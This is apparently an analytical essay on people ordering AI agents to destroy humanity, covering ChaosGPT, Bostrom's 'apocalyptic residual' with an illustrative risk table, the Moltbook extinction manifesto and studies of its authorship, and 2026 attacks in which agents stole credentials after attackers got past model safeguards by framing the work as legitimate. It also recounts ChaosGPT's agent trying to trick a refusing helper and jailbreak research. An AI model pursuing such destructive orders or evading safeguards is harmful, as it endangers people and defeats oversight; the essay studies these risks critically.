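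Hendrycks and colleagues could be right in a looser sense. People often give a model a villain to play so that it will answer questions it would otherwise refuse, and ChaosGPT's maker did this too. The unknown modifications might also have helped. But the agent's requests were mild. The largest bomb ever tested is listed in any encyclopedia, and a model can look it up without any filter failing.

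Agents at that time were inconsistent even about far worse requests. Weng reports that when Boiko and colleagues asked an agent to synthesise known chemical weapons, it accepted 4 of 11 requests and rejected 7, five of them only after searching the web. So it isn't strange that ChaosGPT's main agent went along while its helper refused. The main agent had also received a character and five goals, while the helper had received only the task that the main agent wrote for it. That difference could have been enough to produce different answers even if both ran on the same model.

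### Why it achieved nothing

Auto-GPT was bad at almost everything in April 2023 and far too unreliable to conquer the world. Zvi wrote that it had so far accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", which he softened only slightly by mentioning the market research. Users with ordinary goals, such as a report on headphones, found that it lost focus, got caught in loops and left things half finished.

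*Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023), a paper on getting several agents to work together, attributes the loops to the way Auto-GPT chains one thought to the next. The agent couldn't detect that it was stuck or off task, and the paper suggests adding a second agent to supervise it. In normal use, the person approving each command could do some of that supervising, but ChaosGPT's maker had turned off the approval step.

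Weng adds that language models had trouble adjusting their plans when something unexpected happened. The main agent had this trouble when the helper refused. It tried one crude trick, and when that failed, it went back to running Google searches without assessing whether it needed more research on weapons or what it would do with the results.

Memory was another weakness, although the video's title advertised it. The standing text included a warning that the model's short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words, roughly eight pages, and an instruction to save anything important to files immediately. Auto-GPT also kept a long-term memory, by default in a file on the user's computer, from which it could retrieve earlier notes. This helps with looking up a fact but is much less useful for following a plan over weeks, because the model has to work out what to retrieve and why it mattered.

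The agent also had no access to anything dangerous. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, ChaosGPT lacked "both the intelligence and the means" to operate such weapons. It had a search engine and possibly a Twitter account, and there is no sign that its maker gave it money, passwords or useful contacts. Aum Shinrikyo had far greater resources, and its biological weapons still failed.

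ChaosGPT's most promising tool was the ability to run code, since a skilled programmer can do a lot of damage with an internet connection. But Hendrycks and colleagues judged that it couldn't hack computers, or survive and spread. A forum member likewise called it more of a troll bot than a hacker, with no advantage over the people who already try to break into important systems.

The maker may not have wanted it to succeed. Besides the publicity, one small clue is that the only Twitter account ChaosGPT followed was OpenAI's, as Futurism noticed. Weng's list contains no command for following accounts, so a person probably did it, apparently as a joke. Several people on OpenAI's forum called the project clickbait.

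The maker ignored a plain warning and let a program with orders to cause destruction run code without supervision. That was careless, though the most likely harm was to the maker's own computer and finances. Auto-GPT's developers told users to set spending limits and recommended that tasks needing high security be run in a virtual machine, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. It is not known whether the maker did either.

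The most natural reading is that ChaosGPT was a stunt, but its maker's sincerity probably made little difference to the result. The same software would have run much the same Google searches that month for someone who truly wanted everyone dead.

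## 2023 to 2025: the argument that someone will always try

ChaosGPT frightened some people even though they agreed it was incompetent. In the same month, users of an internet forum about AI risk argued that the incompetence was temporary. They reasoned that somebody had ordered a machine to kill everyone "for the lulz" (for laughs), that better machines were coming, and that plenty of people would be ready to give them the same order.

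One user had been working through elaborate scenarios in which an AI pretends to cooperate until it is strong enough to win. After ChaosGPT, they thought it more likely that somebody would just tell a later version to destroy the world.

Much AI safety research goes into alignment, which in its simplest form means getting a system to do what the people in charge of it want. Perfect obedience would be a great achievement, but a perfectly obedient system would also have obeyed ChaosGPT's maker. If someone will always give orders like that, safety also requires measures that work when the user intends harm, such as refusals that nobody can talk the model out of, limits on who gets access, or defences against whatever the agent does.

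The argument has four steps: people give destructive orders to weak agents for fun, strong agents will reach a great many people, at least one of those people will give a strong agent the same order, and one will be enough. ChaosGPT is good evidence for the first step but no evidence for the last. The argument depends most on the third step, for which Bostrom had made a general case in 2019, before anyone could run such an agent at home.

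### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He regards it as luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

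He thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city if bombs had been that easy to make. He calls such people the apocalyptic residual, those who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". Their motives could include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, or a wish to see what would happen. The threat of punishment wouldn't stop them, even if the police were certain to catch every one.

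He believes in the residual because people vary so much. He expects some fraction of humanity to choose any action, however immoral or self-defeating, especially once it is a "culturally salient affordance", something everybody knows a person can do, as bombing a city would be after the first attack. ChaosGPT made ordering an AI to end the world a little more salient, though people also saw the order fail.

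The number of such people needed depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same year's work produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom's general remedy for this kind of threat is surveillance, and he sketches an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković replies that Bostrom pays little attention to who is in the residual and that its size isn't fixed. Ćirković thinks totalitarianism radicalises many of the people living under it, so watching everyone might enlarge the residual. He also thinks even an easy method of destruction probably requires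 a minimum number of people working together.

The first of these points is plausible, but it still needs testing, because his main example is fictional. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a character invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death.

### A worked example

The expected number of successful destroyers is the number of people with access to a strong enough agent, times the share of them who are willing to try, times the share of those who can succeed. All the numbers in the table are invented and only illustrate how the result changes with the inputs.

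| What changes | People with access | Share willing | Share of those able | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |
| More access | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10 | almost 100% |
| Less access | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| More willing | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | almost 100% |
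| Fewer willing | 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| More able | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | all | 100 | almost 100% |
| Fewer able | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

An expected number of one is an average, so the actual number could be zero or three. If people act independently and the expected number is *n*, the chance of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−n</sup>, or about 63 per cent when *n* is one.

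A hundredfold change in any of the three factors can move the chance that somebody succeeds from about even to near certainty, or to almost nothing. Small improvements make little difference when the expected number of successes is well above one. Halving it from 100 to 50 still leaves somebody almost certain to succeed, while halving it from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance from 63 to 39 per cent.

The share of people willing to try is the hardest to estimate. Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", but he offers no measurement.

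The factor AI is most likely to change is the share of people able to carry out an attack. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had people who were willing to use biological weapons, but not enough who knew how to make them work. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to raise the number of people with the skills by orders of magnitude. The estimate already covers both access and ability. If one person in a million were willing, the expected number of willing people among the 30,000 would be 0.03, or about a 3 per cent chance that there is even one. If AI assistants raised the 30,000 to 30 million, the expected number would be 30.

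Bostrom thinks halving the number of people who want destruction would cut the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only about 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so the number needed is about as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

His figure is easy to reproduce. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. Going from 1 to 8,000 takes about 3.9 tenfold steps, and going from 1 to 4,000 takes about 3.6. He assumes the risk is proportional to the number of steps, so halving the 8,000 cuts the risk by about 8 per cent.

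### How many people want everyone dead

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, found surprisingly little discussion of the question. Most terrorists wouldn't want to destroy the world, because they can't achieve their goals if everyone is dead. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

The more likely candidates Torres lists include believers who think the world must end in order to be saved, ecoterrorists who would sacrifice humanity for the biosphere, and people like school shooters who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Negative utilitarians, who think morality is ultimately about minimising suffering, are a stranger case. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that their view seems to call for destroying humanity, since nobody would be left to suffer.

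Even people with terrible aims may not want human extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) separates four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a worldwide or apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these as their ultimate goal. Ted Kaczynski, for example, wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humans to die out. Someone like him might never tell an AI agent to "destroy humanity", yet could still cause what Bostrom counts as devastation, which starts at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

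None of this shows how many people would try. The closest researchers have come is surveying people about their "need for chaos", a wish to tear down the established order. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports that about 15 per cent of the US population desires chaos. PsyPost (2022) puts the share with a high need for chaos at 20 per cent, but quotes the researchers as saying that a considerable fraction of this group don't want destruction for its own sake and imagine rebuilding society's institutions without violence.

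A more recent survey included a much more relevant question. In *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) asked 817 German speakers whether they fantasised about a natural disaster that would wipe out most of humanity so that a small group could start again. The average answer was 1.60 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and at least half the participants chose 1. Someone did choose 7, but the question described a natural disaster that some people survive, rather than a deliberate attempt to kill everyone.

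The participants came from a paid online panel and don't represent the population of any country. The bigger problem is that surveys are the wrong tool for finding something so rare, even with a better sample. If the residual is one person in a million, a survey of 817 people will almost certainly miss it. A survey of a million might reach one member of it, along with thousands of people who weren't answering seriously. In the German study, three people, or roughly one in 300 participants, admitted at the end that they hadn't been serious.

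The same survey is relevant to another weakness in the arithmetic, which depends on the share of willing people who are also able. That share may differ from the share among everyone else. Participants with a higher need for chaos tended to have less self-control, which the researchers describe as helping people stick to long-term goals. The correlation was modest, at −0.27 on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Need for chaos correlated more strongly, at 0.48, with the belief that political violence can be justified.

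If the residual resembles these people, its members may be worse than average at carrying out a long plan. That would be somewhat reassuring with today's weapons, but much less so with a strong agent, which could keep working on the plan for them.

Hendrycks and colleagues point to a far larger pool when they mention that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 per cent of the population. This figure is a very poor proxy for the share of people who want everyone dead, because people with little empathy still want money, status and company, all of which depend on other people. If it were a good proxy, about 900 of the 30,000 people who can create new pathogens would be willing to destroy the world, and it would be hard to explain why none of them has started a pandemic.

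### People who would welcome replacement

Some people wouldn't mind if AI took humanity's place. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, considers AIs humanity's rightful heirs and has called it "speciesist" for humans to insist on staying in control. They quote the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thinks humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and is content with that. Richard Sutton, another leading AI scientist, goes further, saying that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

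Hendrycks and colleagues present these remarks, all from 2023 or earlier, in a discussion of accelerationism, the push for unrestricted AI development. They call that sentiment alarmingly common among leading researchers and technology executives, but do not say how many hold it.

None of the remarks is a proposal to kill anyone. A person can expect machines to outlast humanity, and even find the idea beautiful, without wanting to hasten anyone's death. Philosophers also discuss whether extinction by superintelligence would be bad, and Torres treats "pro-extinctionist" views as one of three main positions on the question, but defending such a view in a journal is very different from acting on it.

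People who welcome replacement by AI matter to the argument because some of them have the access and ability that most would-be destroyers lack. They might release a powerful AI on principle, or decline to stop one that was already taking over, but they would be unlikely to set up another ChaosGPT. Hendrycks and colleagues think a released AI could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to harm humans. A prankster's order to "destroy humanity" is not evidence of how likely this is.

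### Whether one person would be enough

Several forum users rejected the last step of the argument. They said that governments and large companies will have stronger systems than a lone destroyer, and much more computing power even if somebody leaks the model. Agents working to stop the destroyer's agent would outnumber it.

This is a good reply wherever defence can keep up with attack. With encryption, for example, a careful defender can often hold off a much better-funded attacker. The reply is less convincing for biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced it. A government with a better AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but it would still have to manufacture the doses and give them to people.

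Other users expected that somebody would use an agent to do serious damage long before anyone could end the world with one, and that governments would then restrict access. This is probably the most hopeful reply, and it fits the way governments often behave. However, it depends on dangerous abilities arriving gradually and on governments being able to take away access, which they can't do for open-weight models.

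A first disaster would also draw attention to the method, for the reason Bostrom gives about salient actions. The Tokyo subway attack alarmed American officials, but according to George Tenet it also interested al-Qaeda.

The forum post *What about an AI that’s SUPPOSED to kill us* proposes designing a murderous AI on paper to learn which goals developers should avoid giving to real ones. The writer admits that somebody might use the results to kill everyone, but argues that a person with the motive and intelligence to do that could use CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, instead. That is a fair point about people who are already experts, but it fails for everyone else if the agent supplies the expertise they lack.

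### Whether the order matters

Many people who worry about AI takeover would say the order to destroy or dominate is a distraction. One forum user thought ChaosGPT was exactly as dangerous as Auto-GPT told to make cookies. Money, computing power and its own survival would help a capable enough agent achieve almost any goal, and it could do terrible harm in pursuing them.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) fits this view. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to escape human control. In its account, misalignment or pure malfunction turns this state into a disaster, and neither requires a malicious user.

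If this is right, the risk is greater, because it no longer depends on the share of people willing to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who runs a strong agent could cause one, including people who only asked for something harmless, such as cookies.

But the objection applies mainly to very capable agents that nobody has managed to align. With weaker agents, the instructions matter a great deal, since an agent told to make cookies would have had no reason to look up the Tsar Bomba. Instructions also matter if researchers succeed at making agents obedient. An agent told to make cookies would then be safe, while one told to destroy humanity would be more dangerous than before because it would do as it was told.

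A malicious user can also help create the state of vulnerability. Someone who wants an agent to take over might give it money, passwords and anything else it asked for, while someone who wants help baking cookies has no reason to share their bank details. Even ChaosGPT's maker, who may well have been joking, switched off the step at which a person approves each command.

### What a joke can show

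Gabriel and colleagues, in a study led by Google DeepMind, say ChaosGPT was "perhaps intended as a joke". They also use it as an example of an assistant that seeks power for reasons that come from outside it, and trace those reasons to "the malicious user". These two descriptions of the maker are hard to reconcile, but their point about the agent holds either way, because the program received the same text whatever its maker was thinking.

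The maker's intention matters a lot more for predicting what other people will do. Telling a feeble program to destroy humanity is funny to some people because the program can't do it. Most people who make that joke would presumably stop once a program could. So we can infer almost nothing about the size of the apocalyptic residual from the number of people who enjoyed ChaosGPT.

The record of trolls supports this up to a point. One forum user observed that trolls regularly go beyond harmless fun but have seldom killed anyone. Another pointed out that people were writing computer viruses for fun in the 1980s. Those viruses worked, and some of the people who wrote them released them anyway. Evidently pranksters don't always stop when a tool becomes effective, at least if the victims are strangers and the damage is to their computers.

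Joking could also make it harder to notice people who sincerely want to destroy humanity. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine a future in which people commit atrocities in realistic simulations and compete on leaderboards for shock value. Talk of destroying humanity becomes common, and anyone can pass it off as humour.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story, some people begin to sincerely want humanity destroyed. A few want justice for past evils, and others want to end suffering, to give AI a fresh start without humans, or to feel the power of killing everyone. Groups of them use the simulations to rehearse a real attack until it works. Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility and have no data on whether jokes lead to sincere desires. Their claim that jokes can hide serious intent is easier to believe, since outsiders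 still can't be sure whether ChaosGPT's maker was serious.

ChaosGPT is better evidence for a different worry, that people could destroy the world without sincerely wanting to. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a button that would destroy the world. None of them wants to press it, but each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so by accident in any decade. The chance that all 500 avoid it for a decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1 per cent, so civilisation would almost certainly end within ten years.

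A joker with a strong agent could be in much the same position. Someone who remembers ChaosGPT as a program that googled bombs and posted two tweets, and who doesn't know how much agents have improved, might give the same order to a far better one, expecting another funny video. ChaosGPT's maker went ahead despite a plain warning on the screen, and somebody else could plausibly do the same. Reducing the number of people who hate humanity wouldn't help much because, as Torres notes, good character seems unconnected to avoiding mistakes.

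## Moltbook in early 2026: calls for extinction posted through agents

In January 2026, an agent called Evil published a manifesto for human extinction on Moltbook, a new forum where AI agents talk to each other and humans are only meant to watch. ChaosGPT's maker had shown that agent's orders on screen, but the public saw only Evil's manifesto and could not tell what its owner had asked for or whether a person had typed the whole thing.

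### How an agent comes to post

Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, opened Moltbook on 28 January as a forum resembling Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities for different topics. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he bought a Mac mini, installed the agent program OpenClaw on it and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Futurism reports that he told the New York Times he wanted the agent to do something more ambitious than answer emails. Schlicht left the programming to AI and boasted that he hadn't written a line of code.

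Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Its default persona file, quoted by Lewis in *Autoreflection* (2026), includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent given that instruction might well muse about its inner life unprompted.

An agent is activated by its "heartbeat", a scheduled timer that gives it a checklist to work through. To sign an agent up for Moltbook, its owner tells it about the site and then claims its account through X, as BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* explains. The agent installs Moltbook's instructions, which add the forum to its heartbeat. From then on, it regularly fetches a fresh checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. It reads the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next heartbeat. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues,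 2026) gives the interval as 30 minutes, while a study by Ning Li gives it as at least four hours. Moltbook changed its instructions six times in 40 days, which may explain the difference.

So an agent can post while its owner is asleep. The owner can still shape what it writes through the persona file, or message it at any time and tell it to post something specific.

### The manifesto and its upvotes

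Evil's post was titled "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE". The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quotes the lines "Humans are a failure. Humans are made of rot and greed" and lists the post's four articles as "The Human Plague", "Shatter The Cage", "The Final Deletion" and "The World of Steel". We Got This Covered, which credits The Sun, adds the post's complaint that humans have used AIs as slaves, its claim that AIs are "the new gods", and its description of humanity as a "biological error that must be corrected by fire". These passages contain a goal, a role and a motive, but no plan or know-how.

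Some of the press took the manifesto at face value. *Moltbook is new social media platform exclusively for AI* (2026) said that AI bots were "ready to delete humanity". Bryan Johnson, a technology investor, shared a screenshot of the manifesto. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, though he didn't single out Evil.

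Others were unimpressed from the start. Tech Brew (2026) predicted that any version of Moltbook would probably produce a "scary destroy-all-humans manifesto", and Gizmodo's *It Turns Out Social Media for AI Agents Is a Security Nightmare* pointed out that bots trained on Reddit posts will post like Redditors. By 3 February, Fortune (2026) was describing the talk of extinction as apparently "largely fake". Karpathy also backed down, conceding in a reply reproduced in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that much of the activity was "explicitly prompted" and meant to turn attention into advertising revenue.

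Much of the alarm came from the belief that other agents agreed with Evil. A commenter on *36,000 AI agents are now speedrunning civilization* found the manifesto in third place with 44,000 upvotes. Other reports put the count at 65,000, and We Got This Covered later put it at more than 111,380. But there was little discussion under the manifesto, and one of the agents that replied mocked it as "edgy".

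These counts are unlikely to be a true tally of agents' opinions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a little over 15,000 agents a day were posting or commenting in early February. Some agents may vote without writing anything, but 65,000 upvotes on one post would still require an extraordinary turnout. In the researchers' collection of 1.3 million posts, more than half had no upvotes and the highest count was 7,858. The researchers attribute the shortage of votes to the heartbeat, which drove agents to comment but not to upvote.

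The total was also easy to inflate. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth describe a post in which the poster predicted it would get a lot of upvotes and apologised for tricking the agents. It got 26,729 upvotes. The Decoder reports that researchers found the ranking and vote counts were broken. Scott Alexander, who looked through the forum for his blog Astral Codex Ten, saw posts with only one or two upvotes each and couldn't work out what was going on.

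### Who was able to post

The security company Wiz found a more basic problem within minutes. Moltbook's web page contained a key to its database, which lacked the rules that should have limited what strangers could do with it. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone who found the key could read every agent's login credentials and post as any of them. They could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Moltbook fixed the last of these flaws early on 1 February, after the manifesto had gone viral.

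A person could pose as an agent without hacking anything. Moltbook accepted posts from any program with an account and had no way to check whether an AI had written them. A human could register an "agent", write a few paragraphs about the age of steel and post them with a single command.

The database listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Probably few owners had close to 88, because the site set no limit on registrations and one person could create millions of accounts with a simple loop. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That fairly describes who owned the accounts, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts, because owners could leave their agents to run on their heartbeats.

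Researchers have made different assumptions about the human role on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society with "no human users in the interaction loop", which is very hard to reconcile with what Wiz found. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more careful, and says that public traces alone aren't enough to determine how much came from human prompting and how much from the agents.

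### Reading authorship from the clock

Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, thought the timing of posts could settle more than that, because an agent that posts on its heartbeat should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person prompting it at will would break the rhythm. Li published a first analysis on 7 February and then extended it to 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days (Li 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*).

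The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 4.2 and 3.8 hours, and another leaves gaps of 0.1, 11, 0.3 and 4.6 hours. Both average one post every 4 hours. The first agent's gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.14 hours, so its coefficient is about 0.04. The second agent's gaps have a standard deviation of about 4.4 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.1.

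Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and those in between as mixed. The calculation leaves out comments, because agents often comment in reaction to others, and it requires at least five posts from each agent. Only 9,838 agents had enough posts, and the other 46,000 or so could not be classified. Of those classified, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced and 29.9 per cent were mixed. The autonomous group was about 1,500 agents, or fewer than 3 per cent of all agents in the data.

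Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that made headlines. Claims of consciousness, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular agents. The earliest anti-human post came from an agent in the mixed group, with a score of 0.881. Li doesn't name that agent, so the score may not be Evil's. Two of the agents that posted first on a theme had no usable score.

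The timing of the anti-human posts couldn't show whether people were behind them, so Li compared posts from before and after a shutdown. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that a theme should shrink after the restart if it depended on people pushing it. Cryptocurrency promotion, which is not in the table, fell 2.48-fold.

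| Theme | Share of posts before | Share after restart | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-human content | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.22-fold |
| Agents writing about "my human" | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.93-fold |
| Crustafarianism | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.88-fold |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.53-fold |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.55-fold |

Anti-human content fell furthest, and Li concludes that people were probably responsible for it. Even at the height of the scare, it made up only about one post in 230, as the table shows.

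### How far the timing evidence goes

Lewis, a philosopher who studied the same forum, accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of a machine but calls irregular posting "only evidential". An agent may run off schedule because somebody mentioned it, or stop posting because its owner closed a laptop or ran out of credit. It may also check the forum and decide not to post.

Suppose an agent checks Moltbook exactly every four hours and has a one-in-five chance of posting each time, with no human involved. In the long run, it would have a coefficient of about 0.89, almost the same as the 0.881 of the agent behind the earliest anti-human post. We should therefore expect mixed scores from many agents that run entirely on their own.

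Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same measure to the 100 most active agents that were still posting in March and found 99 of them irregular. Those agents were plainly automated. One produced 58,995 posts and comments, typically 0.012 seconds apart. This shows that an uneven rhythm can come from a script working in bursts as well as from a person at a keyboard, though it isn't a direct test of Li's method, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments and Li didn't.

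Li also stresses that none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the first posters had a score and only 15.3 per cent of scored agents counted as autonomous. Four scored agents picked at random would all fall outside that group about half the time (0.847 to the power of 4 is 0.51).

The comparison before and after the restart also has problems. Writing about "my human" fell almost fourfold, which Li attributes to a disruption of Moltbook's own suggested topics, so a steep fall doesn't necessarily mean that people were writing the posts. Anti-human content may also have faded as news stories do. In Li's first version, which ended on 5 February, it had fallen only 3.05-fold. Five more days of data brought that to 7.22-fold, which is what we would see if people were simply tiring of the joke. The search terms were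 also loose. They included "obsolete" and "humans are", and would have caught a post saying that humans are kind.

The details of the interruption are also unclear. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the revised version of the paper dates it from the afternoon of 31 January to the early afternoon of 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. During that period, Wiz edited a live post after midnight on 1 February, and Lewis quotes posts from both 1 and 2 February. Li reports that irregular agents came back first, making up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours. Elsewhere the revised version says the reverse, explaining a burst of regular posting after the restart by saying that heartbeat agents resumed before their owners did. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

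The results also changed between versions. The autonomous share fell from 26.5 to 15.3 per cent and the human-influenced share rose from 36.8 to 54.8 per cent, partly because Li had more days of data and raised the minimum from three posts to five. In the first version, irregular agents were also more likely to have throwaway owner accounts and promotional content, which gave the method some independent support, but that support disappeared in the larger dataset. Li has no sample of posts whose true authorship is known, so nobody can say how often the method is wrong.

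Li's broad conclusion that people were involved in much of what went viral is probably still right. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, traced several of the most famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. Stewart's findings and the open database are better evidence for this conclusion than the exact percentages.

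### What nobody knows about Evil

Timing can at best show when a person stepped in, not what they had already written in the persona file. An owner could tell an agent to despise humanity, leave it running on its heartbeat for two weeks, and it would still be scored as fully autonomous. The persona file is far more useful than timing for working out whether somebody built an agent to call for extinction, but no one has published Evil's persona file.

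Owners shape their agents. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners that summer, when Moltbook was still running and 181,585 agents had posted or commented there. All 11 had set up their agents themselves and given them guidance or material, and all described some wish to explore. However, people who post manifestos as a hoax probably wouldn't agree to an interview under their own names.

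People had ordinary reasons to post things like the manifesto. Li found 118 identical posts that read "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". Karma is Moltbook's word for the points that upvotes earn, and whoever was behind those posts was using hostility to humans as a slogan to collect them. Evil's author may also have wanted karma, or may have wanted to frighten journalists, which the manifesto did.

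It is also possible that no person asked for "The Final Deletion". In 2024 Lewis set up a character on Butterflies, an app for AI personas, and told it to apply existentialist philosophy to itself. Within hours, without Lewis asking for this, it had turned into a malevolent machine bent on destroying cities with drones and malicious code, though it couldn't write a working line of Python. A model given only a dramatic name and a vague instruction to become someone could plausibly have produced "The Final Deletion" without being asked.

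Evil may not be a deliberately destructive project. Its owner may have asked only for a shocking post, or a person may have typed the text into a form. Nobody has shown that Evil did anything other than post.

Moltbook's database stored owners' email addresses and X accounts, so the company could probably find the account that registered Evil. Even that might not identify the author, because until 1 February anyone with Evil's key could have posted in its name.

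## Late 2025 to December 2026: stronger agents and a project that cites researchers

ChaosGPT's model tried to carry out the order to destroy humanity, but it only searched Google and posted on Twitter. A more capable model would do more harm only if it also tried to carry out such an order. By late 2026, agents could break into real companies, and criminals had got some of them to do it. It is much less clear whether the models running those agents would try to carry out an order to kill everyone.

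### Whether a model would accept the order

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that people could get chatbots to answer requests that developers had trained them to refuse. Its example was a request for a plan to destroy humanity. The resulting plan was too generic to help anyone carry it out.

*Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (November 2025) examined how ten Chinese models continued stories in which an AI has a grievance against humans. The researchers wrote 70 short openings on themes such as revenge, seizing power and escaping control. They then had language models write many more in the role of a novelist, and ended up with 2,138, half in Chinese and half in English.

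Another model graded every continuation from 0 to 1, once for hostility towards humans and once for how real a threat it posed. Even when told to be loyal to humans, the ten models averaged between 0.22 and 0.66 for hostility in English and between 0.05 and 0.40 for threat. The researchers also tested the models on Zou and colleagues' standard set of harmful requests, and no model averaged above 0.1.

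They think this gap shows that their test exposes a far worse problem than older ones did. The gap comes at least partly from the grading rules. An answer that calmly explains how to build a bomb expresses no hatred of humanity, so it would get a low hostility score, and the rules don't allow a high threat score when hostility is low.

The bigger weakness is that finishing a horror story doesn't commit a model to doing anything. Models that are better at telling stories may score higher because they write better villains. Qwen-VL-Max scored 0.56 for hostility in English, while its December 2024 version scored 0.24. It is also awkward that the DeepSeek model that wrote most of the openings got the highest hostility score in English, with another DeepSeek model grading the answers.

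To test something closer to action, the researchers offered the models a choice of tools, half for protecting humans and half for destroying them. The models tended to pick the destructive ones. But no model can operate such tools yet, as the researchers acknowledge, and the models still made their choice at the end of a story about a vengeful AI.

Some research the paper cites suggests the opposite. Yi and colleagues found that advanced models get worse at playing a character as the character becomes less moral, and that they have the most trouble with deceit and manipulation. ChaosGPT's maker asked for a character close to the kind that models play worst.

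Crimes committed in 2026 are better evidence that agents obey, because the agents had real orders and real tools. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a group of agents that stole logins for someone who wanted money. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026), apparently about the same attack, attributes the finding to Google's threat researchers.

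Agents also attacked Taiwan's government in a four-day operation in early July, which the Israeli security company Dream described in August. The Financial Times reported it first, according to CyberScoop. The attackers built their system from open-source agent software, including OpenClaw, and got past the models' safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate. Working up to eight at a time, the agents broke into 85 government accounts and reached more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Furze's *Rogue AI*. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, blames suspected Chinese hackers, but SecurityBrief Asia notes that Dream had only linguistic evidence of a Chinese-speaking operator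 and no link to a state.

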